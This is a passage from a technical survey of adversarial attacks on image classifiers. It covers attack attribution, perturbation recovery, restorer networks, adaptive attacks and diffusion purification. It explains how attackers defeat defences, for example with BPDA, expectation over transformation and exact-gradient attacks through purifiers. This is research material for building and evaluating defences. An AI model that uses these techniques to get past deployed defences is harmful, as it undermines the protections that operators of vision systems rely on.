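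*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tested whether a network trained on 17 generators could identify which one made an image and reject images from ten others. The network scored 0.875 on a measure that combines both tasks, where 1 is perfect. Rejection was weakest for fine-tuned versions of known generators, whose images the network attributed with high confidence to related known generators. A similar system for attacks might classify a new variant of PGD as ordinary PGD. It might be better at flagging a spatial distortion as unknown, but that wouldn't reveal the rule that produced the distortion.

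### Recovering the perturbation

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a denoising network D to recover the perturbation itself. Its output is an estimate x̂ of the clean image, from which they calculate two more estimates:

x̂ = D(x′),  δ̂ = x′ − x̂,  x̂′ = x + δ̂

Suppose an attack raised a pixel from 100 to 108 and D returns 103. The estimated perturbation is then 5, and the estimated adversarial pixel is 105. Calculating x̂′ requires the true clean image, which is available in training and testing but not in real use.

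The training loss has a pixel term and two prediction terms:

L = E‖D(t(x′)) − t(x)‖₁ + λ · E[ CE(f̂(x̂), f̂(x)) + CE(f̂(x̂′), f̂(x′)) ]

Here f̂ is a fixed VGG-19 classifier, and the cross-entropy CE penalises differences between its predictions. The first prediction term compares the predictions for the clean estimate and the clean image, and the second compares those for the two adversarial images. The constant λ is 0.025, and t is a random change to both images of a pair, either cropping and padding or pasting in part of another picture. The prediction terms also use these changed images, but only when the change doesn't alter VGG-19's labels.

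Gong and colleagues measure pixel error as the average L2 distance between x̂ and x. They also count how often the classifier gives x̂ the same label as x (clean agreement) and x̂′ the same label as x′ (attack agreement), and they compare heat maps of the image regions the classifier relied on.

Both kinds of agreement are necessary because a method can restore the correct label without recovering the attacker's perturbation. In a comparison test, running PGD again on adversarial images, this time towards the true class, gave clean agreement of 82.6% to 99.8% but attack agreement of only 4.8% to 7.2%. It also moved the images further from the originals. A restorer's classification accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it has recovered what the attacker did.

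The training data contained FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on five ImageNet classifiers. On new images with the same attacks and classifiers, a plain denoiser trained only on pixel error had the lowest pixel error, 9.3 compared with 13.0 for the full method. But its clean agreement was 42.8%, compared with 85.7% for the full method. The next table shows how the full method did on these attacks and on others that were new in some way.

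| Test | What was new | Clean agreement | Attack agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner | Images only | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| AutoAttack | Algorithm, some targets | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| Feature Attack | Algorithm, one target | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| PGD on a smoothed classifier | Target | 76.1% | 61.5% |
| PGD on CIFAR-10 | Dataset | 71.8% | 99.6% |
| PGD aimed at the denoiser too | Target | 36.3% | 57.1% |
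| Wasserstein attack | Rule for allowed changes | 97.5% | 37.5% |

AutoAttack combines several noise attacks, and Feature Attack makes the classifier's internal features resemble those of another image. Both add bounded noise, so they test new algorithms within one family of attacks. The prediction terms and image changes made a large difference on Feature Attack, where the plain denoiser's attack agreement was only 27.0%.

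Only the Wasserstein attack limits how much brightness moves between pixels and how far, so one pixel can change a lot if a neighbour offsets it. The denoiser restored the right label on almost every image, but what it removed reproduced the attacker's label on only 37.5%. Gong and colleagues attribute the difficulty to low clean agreement, but in their results the low score is attack agreement. The plain denoiser also reached 92.5% clean agreement, so these attacks may have been easy to undo.

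*A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023) points out that learned denoisers like this one are not guaranteed to recover the true perturbation. It seeks a guarantee by requiring that a pretrained generative model can produce the clean image.

### One texture per attack

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, trained a U-Net to output the perturbation directly. A U-Net compresses an image and rebuilds it, with shortcuts that preserve fine detail. The training loss here penalizes differences between the output and the true perturbation, which is zero everywhere for clean images. It also penalizes errors the target classifier makes after the output is subtracted from the image. A second network then uses the output to classify the image as clean or attacked.

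Both networks were trained on one attack against one CIFAR-10 classifier, then tested on a different attack, a different classifier or both. Changing the classifier hardly affected accuracy. After training on PGD against ResNet-50, the system was right on 100% of test images when the PGD attacks were against MobileNetV2 or VGG-19. Accuracy depended much more on the attack. The table gives accuracy with ResNet-50 as the target throughout. Half the test images were clean, so guessing gives 50%.

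| Training attack | Tested on PGD | Tested on Carlini-Wagner | Tested on DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 50.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepFool | 50.0% | 50.3% | 89.9% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that perturbations from one attack method have the same texture whatever the target. This agrees with the cross-classifier results in *PRAT*.

The one-way transfer from PGD to Carlini-Wagner is harder to explain. If both detectors relied on a trace shared by the two attacks, transfer should work in both directions. Dong and colleagues suggest that PGD's perturbations are simpler. The detector trained on Carlini-Wagner may instead have learned a peculiarity of the software that made those images.

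Training the detector on all three attacks together gave broader coverage. It recognised a version of FGSM with momentum, AutoAttack, and a single-pixel attack with reportedly high accuracy, although none of them were in its training data. But a detector only has to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones, which is much easier than identifying what the attacker did.

### What the attacks might share

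The attacks are different enough to tell apart, yet a denoiser trained on three of them recovers much of the perturbation from others that add bounded noise. One possible explanation is that these attacks all add high-frequency noise, which is fine variation from pixel to pixel that natural images mostly lack. The JPEG estimates may work well for the same reason, since JPEG removes that kind of detail.

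Goebel and colleagues came closest to testing it. Before training their network, they applied a filter that keeps only fine detail. This raised average precision from 0.921 to 0.955 for detecting attacks and from 0.919 to 0.961 for separating clean, FGSM and PGD images, but lowered it from 0.925 to 0.834 for identifying the target network. Much of the algorithm's trace therefore seems to be in the fine detail, while some of the target's trace is in what the filter removes. They tried only two closely related algorithms, so the result may not hold for others.

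Attacks may also exploit the same non-robust features, the predictive but easily reversed patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe. Gong and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they replaced VGG-19 in the loss with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, pixel error fell from 13.0 to 10.1, but clean agreement also fell, from 85.7% to 57.9%. If removing fine noise were enough, agreement should have improved. An adversarially trained classifier is less sensitive to non-robust features, so a loss based on it may not penalise the denoiser for leaving them in the image. Gong and colleagues instead attribute the drop to that classifier's lower accuracy on clean images.

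The transfer could also come from what the denoiser learned about clean images, which would fit the Wasserstein result. Traces of the original class may also help. In *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024) hypothesise that attacks mainly alter the neurons that drive a classifier's decision and that information about the true class remains in many of the others.

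An experiment could separate the main explanations by training two denoisers, one on PGD perturbations and the other on scrambled versions that have the same size and frequency content but no longer fool the classifier. Researchers would then test both on noise attacks not used in training, attacks restricted to low-frequency patterns, and spatial distortions.

If high-frequency noise explains the transfer, the two denoisers should do equally well on ordinary noise attacks, and both should fail on smooth ones. If non-robust features explain it, the denoiser trained on real attacks should do better, including on smooth attacks that exploit the same features. If knowledge of clean images is enough, both should restore the right labels even after smooth attacks and distortions, but their attack agreement should be low.

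## Can a network that restores clean images handle attacks it was not trained on?

Gong and colleagues trained their denoiser to recover the perturbation, so they also checked whether what it removed would still fool the classifier. Most work on restorers, the networks that turn attacked images back into clean ones, aims only to get the classifier to label the restored image correctly. In all the experiments below, the attacker targets only the classifier and doesn't know about the restorer.

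### Training on pairs

CDMA learned from stored pairs to turn a clean image x into an adversarial one x′. A restorer R learns from the same kind of pairs in the opposite direction, typically with a loss of this form:

L = ‖R(x′) − x‖ + a · ‖F(R(x′)) − F(x)‖ + b · L_D

The first term, the pixel loss, compares the restored image with the clean one. Training on it alone tends to produce blurry images, and the small errors that remain can still fool a classifier. The feature loss compares the two images' activations F in a fixed network, which can be the protected classifier or a general-purpose network. Some designs also penalise misclassification directly. The discriminator loss L_D is lower when a second network can't distinguish restored images from clean ones. The constants a and b set the relative weights of the terms.

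APE-GAN, which Jin, Shen and colleagues published in 2019, is an early example that combines a pixel loss with a discriminator loss. HGD, a 2018 denoiser by Liao and colleagues, relies on the classifier's features instead. *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021) compares the two on MNIST after training both on PGD attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.3. On new PGD images, APE-GAN raised the classifier's accuracy from 0% to 91.2%, and HGD raised it to 98.1%. When the PGD budget increased to 0.4, accuracy was only 65.1% with APE-GAN and 24.2% with HGD. On Carlini-Wagner attacks, which were not in the training data, accuracy was 97.7% with APE-GAN and 98.3% with HGD. Both networks did worse against a familiar attack with a larger budget than against an unfamiliar attack that makes small changes.

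### One restorer and six attacks

In *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) set out to build a single restorer that would work against many attacks. They started from pix2pix, a standard method for paired image translation, and added seven residual blocks to each encoder layer of its U-Net generator. A residual block adds a correction to its input, so the network can easily leave parts of an image unchanged. On ImageNet photographs attacked with PGD, these blocks raised accuracy from 58.9% to 69.8%.

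The training loss is

L = L_GAN + 100 · ‖R(x′) − x‖₁ + L_perc

where L_perc compares features from several layers of a fixed VGG19 network. The paper's pseudocode computes L_perc against the attacked image, which would reward the restorer for keeping the perturbation. The formula in the text uses the clean image, and that is presumably what they ran.

The training attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, a version of BIM with momentum (MI-FGSM), AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner. The first five used an L∞ budget of 16/255, and Carlini-Wagner minimised the L2 distance. DeepFool appeared only in testing. All seven belong to one family because they add small, separate changes to pixels, so the experiment tests whether the network can handle a new algorithm but not a new family of attacks.

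Zhang and colleagues also trained six restorers on one attack each to see how well each would handle the other attacks. The table gives the accuracy of an Inception-v3 classifier on ImageNet, with each restorer's own training attack in bold. The test budget was 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, much smaller than in training.

| Restorer trained on | Tested on clean images | FGSM | BIM | PGD | MI-FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | DeepFool |
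|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no restorer) | 76.8% | 25.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| FGSM | 74.8% | **69.2%** | 72.4% | 71.4% | 71.1% | 67.4% | 54.6% | 70.3% |
| BIM | 76.5% | 63.5% | **71.8%** | 70.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 41.2% | 72.1% |
| PGD | 76.4% | 68.3% | 73.4% | **71.1%** | 71.2% | 66.9% | 27.8% | 73.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 75.6% | 69.1% | 72.4% | 72.6% | **71.5%** | 68.0% | 53.5% | 73.9% |
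| Carlini-Wagner | 75.7% | 65.6% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 67.9% | **70.1%** | 61.9% | 72.7% |
| AutoAttack | 73.5% | 64.5% | 69.1% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 66.0% | **70.8%** | 72.1% |

Outside the AutoAttack column, the choice of training attack made little difference. All six restorers brought accuracy to between 63.5% and 73.9%, and all did well on DeepFool.

AutoAttack is a puzzling exception. One of its four components is an improved PGD, yet the restorer trained on PGD did worst against it. Gong and colleagues' denoiser easily handled AutoAttack after training on other noise attacks. Zhang and colleagues made their AutoAttack images with a different software library, and found that AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner changed pixels the most on average. The drop may therefore come from the size or scaling of the perturbations rather than their pattern.

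The restorer trained on all six attacks did only slightly better on average than the best restorer trained on one. It averaged 69.3% over the seven test attacks, compared with 64.6% to 68.7% for the single-attack restorers. Without AutoAttack in the average, four of the six single-attack restorers beat the combined one. On DeepFool, the only test attack it wasn't trained on, the combined restorer reached 72.3%, slightly below the restorers trained only on PGD or only on Carlini-Wagner.

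According to the abstract, the combined restorer raises accuracy from near zero to an average of 72%. That figure matches the result for only one of the three ImageNet classifiers in the study, InceptionResNetV2, which averages 72.4% over seven attacks. The average is 57.3% for ResNet50V2 and 66.3% across all three classifiers.

Methods that were not trained on attacks did almost as well as the trained restorer. Wavelet denoising, which filters out fine noise, and super-resolution, which fills in plausible detail, together averaged 65.5% on the same tests, less than one point behind the restorer. Even randomly resizing and padding the images gave 60.9%. Zhang and colleagues say that their test procedure may have lowered the scores of the competing methods.

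On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right on 94.6% of FGSM images with their restorer, but on only 89.6% of clean images. A perfect restorer would return the clean images and so score 89.6%. Label leakage may explain the higher score. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about the right answer, which a network can learn to exploit. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that label leakage makes adversarially trained classifiers overfit to the perturbations they train on and generalise worse to new attacks. The same could happen to a restorer.

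### Why undoing an attack is easier than making one

The same restoration method can work on very different perturbations. If four neighbouring pixels in a picture of a plain grey wall all have brightness 100, and an attacker raises or lowers each by 8, there are 16 possible patterns. A filter that replaces each pixel with the average of the four completely removes the six patterns with two raised and two lowered pixels. In the eight patterns where three pixels move one way and one moves the other, it cuts the error in every pixel to 4. It does not change the two patterns that move all four pixels in the same direction.

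The attacker has to find out which of the 16 patterns fools the classifier, and the answer changes with the classifier. The filter stays the same because it depends only on walls being smooth in clean images. A generator needs a good model of p(x′ | x, A, f) to produce attacks, whereas a restorer can do much of the restoration with only a model of p(x).

A restorer can succeed without removing the whole perturbation. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool examples often lie just past the class boundary, so a small correction can move them back across it. This probably explains why restorers do so well against both attacks without training on them.

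Zhang and colleagues found that saving attacked images to files and loading them again weakened some attacks. The classifiers' accuracy improved notably, even with a lossless format. They aren't sure why, and ran their tests without saving the images. One likely cause is rounding, because ordinary image files store only whole brightness levels. With a budget of only 2.5 levels, rounding would change the perturbation considerably. If saving and reloading an image can weaken an attack, a restorer's success against that attack is poor evidence that it has learned anything about attacks.

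### Hiding which attack it was

Several designs aim specifically at unseen attacks. The paper that compares APE-GAN and HGD also proposes its own restorer, ARN (adversarial noise removing network). An encoder turns the attacked image into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. A separate classifier predicts the attack from the code, and the encoder learns to prevent it from succeeding. With K attacks in the training data, the encoder's loss is lowest when the classifier gives each attack a probability of 1/K, which is no better than guessing. Since attacks leave recognisable traces, this should force the encoder to discard those traces and keep what the attacked images have in common.

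A second term pushes the codes for every attack towards the same standard Gaussian, much as in a VAE. It is meant to help with attacks that look nothing like the training data. The decoder learns from a pixel loss and a discriminator loss.

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a restorer trained on two versions of PGD, one aimed at any wrong class (untargeted) and one at a chosen class (targeted). Without a restorer, every attack in the table cut accuracy to almost zero.

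| Test attack | In training? | APE-GAN | HGD | ARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, untargeted | Yes | 55.6% | 60.6% | 61.3% |
| PGD, targeted | Yes | 60.9% | 77.0% | 79.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | No | 76.8% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| AutoAttack | No | 39.9% | 57.7% | 61.1% |
| JSMA (alters few pixels) | No | 60.9% | 61.4% | 64.5% |
| Spatial distortion, untargeted | No | 52.8% | 57.1% | 63.2% |
| Spatial distortion, targeted | No | 63.5% | 68.0% | 76.4% |
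| Wasserstein attack | No | 57.2% | 62.3% | 75.8% |

ARN leads HGD by less than one point on untargeted PGD but by 6 to 14 points on the last three attacks. The design should help against these three because they follow different rules from PGD. When the researchers removed the Gaussian term, accuracy against spatial distortion dropped markedly.

However, APE-GAN and HGD also got more than half the images right under every spatial attack, though neither has a feature meant for unseen attack families. ARN did better on all three attacks from outside the noise family than on the untargeted PGD it had trained on. So a high score on a withheld attack may only mean that the attack is easy to undo. A fairer test compares two copies of the same restorer, one trained with the attack and one without it.

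The ARN experiments include such a comparison on MNIST. The second version replaces targeted PGD with untargeted spatial distortion in the training data.

| Test attack | Trained on two PGD attacks | Trained on PGD and spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial distortion, untargeted | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| Spatial distortion, targeted | 86.3% | 92.1% |
| Wasserstein attack | 74.2% | 83.7% |
| PGD, untargeted | 98.2% | 96.3% |
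| PGD, targeted | 98.7% | 97.5% |

Leaving spatial distortion out of training lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points on the untargeted spatial attack and 5.8 points on the targeted one. Including it helped most against the Wasserstein attack, which neither restorer had seen. Because that attack moves brightness between pixels, it may have more in common with spatial distortion than with PGD. So on simple digits, a restorer trained only on noise handles spatial attacks quite well, but training on examples from outside the noise family still helps. There is no such comparison on CIFAR-10, where accuracies are lower and the difference could be much larger.

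*Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* recommends choosing training attacks that roughly cover those a defender expects, and retraining when new attacks appear.

### Moving the image instead of cleaning it

Li, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to rotate, rescale and shift the attacked image. Their "defense transformer" is unrelated to the vision transformers mentioned earlier. A U-Net processes the image, and a second network then chooses six numbers θ that map each position (u, v) to a new one:

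u′ = θ₁₁u + θ₁₂v + θ₁₃,  v′ = θ₂₁u + θ₂₂v + θ₂₃

The loss is the classifier's error on the output. There is no pixel loss, so the output does not have to look like the clean image.

Li and colleagues first checked that suitable transformations exist. They tried up to 1,000 random ones on each attacked CIFAR-10 image and stopped when the classifier gave the right label. This worked for most images, but a defender doesn't know the right label, so can't tell when to stop. A single random transformation cut accuracy on clean images from 93.5% to 37.0%.

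They then trained the network on five noise attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner) and tested it on attacks from other families. It reached between 90.0% and 92.3% on the training attacks. The table compares it with HGD on the withheld attacks.

| Withheld attack (CIFAR-10) | HGD | Learned transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues' spatial attack | 44.7% | 85.6% |
| ADef, another deformation attack | 82.6% | 86.9% |
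| Laidlaw and Feizi's functional attack | 9.0% | 63.5% |
| One-pixel attack | 53.6% | 64.8% |

This is the widest range of withheld families in any of these studies, and the learned transformation beat HGD on all four attacks, but that doesn't show that the network learned anything about them. When Li and colleagues removed the U-Net and kept only the part that rotates, rescales and shifts the image, accuracy was 73.8% on Xiao and colleagues' attack, higher than on two attacks from the training data, FGSM (57.2%) and PGD (64.2%). Xiao and colleagues' attack depends on small, precise displacements, and resampling the image may disturb them whatever they are. This explanation fits ADef less well, because ADef also deforms the image but accuracy on it without the U-Net was only 52.9%. BaRT, a defence that applies a series of random transformations, scored about 81% on both deformation attacks.

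On ImageNet, the learned transformation reached about 61% on the spatial attack after training on FGSM alone. HGD was at most 1.7 points behind, so the large gap on CIFAR-10 may not be typical. Li and colleagues report their results with spatial attacks in the training set only in a supplement, and the comparison with HGD does not show how much withholding those attacks reduced performance.

Li and colleagues' results may also include label leakage. On CIFAR-100, the defended classifier was right on 75.5% of FGSM images, more than the 71.1% of clean images the undefended one got right. They suggest that some clean images the classifier gets wrong resemble FGSM examples, so the network corrects those too. But the network could also be picking up traces of the true label in the perturbation, since their loss rewards a correct label however the network obtains it. Running FGSM with the classifier's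 predicted label instead of the true one would help to settle this.

### Aligning whole distributions

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *General Adversarial Defense Against Black-box Attacks*, object that ordinary losses match images one at a time and neglect the distributions they come from. Their first change is to the pixel loss. The usual version compares both restored images with the clean original. Theirs passes the clean image through the restorer as well and uses that output as the goal for the adversarial one:

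L = E‖R(x) − x‖₁ + E‖R(x′) − R(x)‖₁

Suppose the restorer slightly blurs every image. The usual loss penalises R(x′) for lacking detail that the restorer can't reproduce even from a clean image. With the new loss, R(x′) only has to match R(x), which is equally blurred and therefore easier to match. The discriminator changes in the same way and now treats restored clean images as real and restored adversarial ones as fake.

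The second change uses features inside the classifier. For each class, Xu and colleagues average the features of the clean images and, separately, those of the restored adversarial images, then penalise the distance between the two averages. Further terms keep restored images of the same class close together and those of different classes apart.

Xu and colleagues measured alignment during training with the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2κ), where κ is the error rate of a classifier that tries to tell two sets of images apart. The distance is 2 when the classifier is always right and 0 when it can only guess. Between restored clean and restored adversarial images, it ended close to zero. This shows alignment for the attack that made the training images. The loss has no term for other attacks, so restored images from those attacks could land elsewhere in the protected classifier's feature space.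 Xu and colleagues claim that the method is effective against unseen adversarial samples and that the restorer protects classifiers it was not trained with.

### Letting several restorers compete

If each attack needs its own remedy, different restorers might learn to handle different attacks. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Adversarial defenses via a mixture of generators*, tested this on MNIST. They passed each attacked image through every restorer, had a discriminator score the outputs and updated only the restorer whose output scored highest. Like CycleAdvGAN, the system used unmatched clean and attacked images. It had no digit labels or information about which attack had produced an image.

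The loss does not require the output to show the same digit as the input, so a restorer could turn an attacked 3 into a perfect 8 and still pass the discriminator. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk first trained all the restorers to reproduce their input, which stabilises training and probably discourages such changes.

The system's accuracy fell as they added attacks:

| Attacks and restorers | Each restorer trained on a known attack | All trained together |
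|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.9% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 73.9% | 64.2% |
| 9 | 73.9% | 63.3% |

Four of the nine "attacks" are random noise, including uniform and Gaussian noise so heavy that a person can't recognise the digits. Even a restorer trained only on one of these heavy noise types got no more than 18.9% of the images right. These types account for much of the decline.

The restorers specialised mainly by how heavily the images were damaged, rather than one for each attack. The most common type did well on most of the attacks but never produced the winning output for the two heaviest kinds of noise. Others worked only on those two. A single small network could undo FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and several other attacks. One large restorer, with somewhat more weights than all nine combined, reached 66.7%, slightly better than the group.

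Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk tested on new images, which they describe as previously unseen, but every attack in the test was also in the training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the group would handle a tenth attack.

### Training on random noise instead

Naseer and colleagues trained the same restoration network on attack examples and on random noise, then compared the two, which directly tests whether the network learns anything specific from the attacks. If the noise-trained copy does equally well on a new attack, what it learned about clean images and noise in general is enough to explain the result.

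Their restorer, NRP (neural representation purifier), doesn't learn from standard attacks. For each training photograph, they search within an L∞ budget for the perturbation that most changes the features F of a fixed VGG network:

maximise ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖, with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε

The search starts from random noise and uses no labels, so it cannot leak them. The restorer then learns to reverse the change using feature, pixel and discriminator losses, with by far the largest weight on the feature loss. Naseer and colleagues trained it on 25,000 MS-COCO photographs and tested it on ImageNet pictures.

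NRP was tested in front of an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, using attacks made on other networks with a budget of 16/255. The strongest attack, made on several networks at once, succeeded 31.9% of the time against NRP, 74.5% against APE-GAN and 82.6% against HGD. A version made on ResNet-152 alone succeeded 17.8% of the time against NRP, 53.8% against APE-GAN and 51.8% against HGD. In a separate test, the same ResNet-152 attack succeeded 47.7% of the time against the classifier with no restorer, so the two older restorers, APE-GAN and HGD, seem to have made the classifier slightly more vulnerable to it.

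NRP protected an object detector as well as classifiers. A trained attack cut the detector's score from 59.9 to 8.1, and NRP brought it back to 50.3. These results are strong evidence that NRP generalizes across algorithms, datasets, target networks and tasks. But all the attacks in these tests add noise within an L∞ budget, as the training perturbations do, so Naseer and colleagues did not test NRP on an unseen family of attacks.

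The control was the same network trained to remove Gaussian noise. It was not effective against the strongest attacks tested, which were "translation-invariant", meaning that they smooth the gradient before each step. The resulting perturbations vary less from pixel to pixel, like the two patterns in the grey-wall example that survive averaging. A third copy, trained on FGSM, did better than the Gaussian one but worse than NRP. The restorer must therefore have learned something from adversarial perturbations that it did not learn from Gaussian noise.

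The control doesn't show what the restorer learned from the other perturbations. Gaussian noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so the restorer may have learned from them only how to remove smoother patterns, not which patterns fool classifiers. Training a copy on scrambled adversarial perturbations, as proposed earlier for denoisers, would distinguish between these two explanations.

The same control could also test whether restorers generalise to new families of attacks. Researchers would train three copies of one network, the first on random noise, the second on noise attacks, and the third on noise attacks plus spatial distortion, then test all three on spatial distortion. If the first two did equally well, training on noise attacks would have no advantage over training on random noise against the new family. The gap between the second and third would show how much worse the network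 performs when its training leaves out spatial attacks.

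## Does restoration survive an attacker who knows about it?

A restorer R trains on adversarial examples that an attack algorithm A generates to fool the classifier f. These examples follow p(x′ | x, A, f). Once the defender puts R in front of f, an attacker who knows about R can run A on both networks together. The new examples follow p(x′ | x, A, f∘R), where f∘R means "restore, then classify". R can't have trained on them, because nobody could make them until R was finished. So an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, is unseen even if R trained on attacks with the same algorithm and budget.

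The grey-wall filter averages four neighbouring pixels. If an attacker runs FGSM on the classifier alone, the attack may raise two of these pixels and lower the other two, and the averaging cancels those changes. If the attacker runs FGSM through the filter, the loss has the same gradient for all four pixels because each contributes equally to the average. FGSM therefore moves all four in the same direction, and the filter leaves that change intact.

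Nguyen and colleagues' restorer and Gong and colleagues' restorer both did badly when the attack included them in this way. Retraining on the new examples produces a new restorer, which the attacker can also target.

Simple transformations have the same weakness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that receive web-shop pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence to 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. All four figures were measured on 60 pages.

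Rounding an image to whole brightness levels can weaken an attack, but an attacker who expects the rounding can allow for it. When Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) rounded AutoAttack images this way in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, the classifier got about 38% of them right. This supports the suspicion that rounding explains why Zhang and colleagues' attacks weakened when they saved the images.

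### Misleading gradients

An attacker who runs PGD through a restorer needs the restorer's gradient. Some defences exhibit gradient masking, where the gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32. Most small changes to a pixel don't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. But the defence also enlarges some perturbations that PGD misses. It rounds 47 to 32 and 49 to 64, so a change of 2 levels becomes a change of 32.

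A defence that adds fresh noise each time it runs causes a different problem, because a gradient computed in one run may be a poor guide to the next.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that many defences had seemed robust for reasons like these. They examined two generative defences, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, among others. For defences without useful gradients, they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient with a simpler function, often one that returns its input unchanged. In the rounding example, this replaces a slope of 0 with a slope of 1, so PGD can update the input again.

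For random defences, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over H runs:

(1/H) · Σ ∇J( f(R(x′, ξₕ)), y )

where ξₕ is the noise in run h.

The usual form of BPDA assumes that the defence returns something close to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression but not of diffusion models, which change even clean images substantially. BPDA is therefore a weak test of diffusion purifiers.

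### Cleaning with a model of clean images

Purification does not depend on training attacks, because its generative model learns only from clean data. Defense-GAN (Samangouei and colleagues, 2018) trains a GAN generator G on clean images. Given a suspect image x′, it searches for the code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x′‖² and passes G(z) to the classifier. G should be unable to reproduce perturbations absent from its training data. However, if G can produce an image that the classifier gets wrong, the search will return that image unchanged when an attacker submits it. Dai and colleagues add that early purifiers of this kind often overfitted or had a limited ability to generate images.

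Diffusion models produce more accurate images. The best-known diffusion purifier is DiffPure, from Nie and colleagues in 2022. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, use the same procedure. They first add noise to the suspect image:

xₜ = √ᾱ · x′ + √(1 − ᾱ) · n

where n is Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, from level t back to zero, and the classifier labels the result.

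If ᾱ is 0.9, the first step adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a perturbation budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.063. The typical noise is then about five times the largest perturbation and should hide most of it. More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image, and the model has to generate the details it can't recover.

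Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, measured the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, using an adaptive attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Raising the number of noise steps from 100 to 150 increased robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but cut clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%.

Restoration can reduce clean performance more on other tasks. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) put a diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2 and attacked it with L∞ perturbations of up to 3/255. Heavy noise protected the model against every attack they tried, but it lowered the smallest version's clean classification accuracy from 94.9% to 80.6% and increased the largest version's depth estimation error by 57%. Light noise left clean accuracy intact but gave little protection against attacks that took the denoiser into account. These attacks used a single noise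 draw at each of their 50 steps, so a stronger attack might also defeat heavy noise.

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) tries to ease the trade-off by choosing a noise level for each image. However, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* found that on web-shop pages, estimating the level from the input gave no more robustness than using one level for every page.

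### DiffPure's robustness, as claimed and as re-measured

Computing the exact gradient through a diffusion purifier takes a lot of memory, because the standard method stores the intermediate results of every denoising step. Nie and colleagues approximated the gradient with the adjoint method and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

Later researchers obtained exact gradients with checkpointing, which stores only the image at each step and repeats the other calculations when needed. This solves the memory problem but takes longer. Li and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 noise draws at each step. With 100 denoising steps per draw, the attack runs the diffusion model 400,000 times for one image.

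*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) also used exact gradients. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, and an earlier result from *DiffAttack* (2023). The classifiers and test images differ somewhat, so gaps of a few points mean little.

| Evaluation | How the attacker computed gradients | Robust accuracy |
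|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | BPDA | 86.1% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint approximation | 70.6% |
| *DiffAttack* | Approximation with an extra loss | 46.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 42.8% |

The *DiffAttack* figure agrees with the exact results, but perhaps only by coincidence. Some evaluations stop at the first attack step where the purified image fools the classifier, which may be due to an unlucky noise draw rather than a good attack. If purification causes an error 2% of the time whatever the attacker does, the chance of at least one error in 100 tries is 87%. When Du and colleagues re-ran *DiffAttack* and purified each saved adversarial image 50 times, robust accuracy rose to 61.6%. *DiffAttack*'s weaker gradients seem to have lowered its measured success by about as much as counting chance errors raised it.

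*Keep It Real* (2025) ran into the same difficulty. It reports a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% after 100 attack steps against a purifier with only nine diffusion steps. It also warns that the purifier's randomness can make the classifier misclassify images it otherwise gets right.

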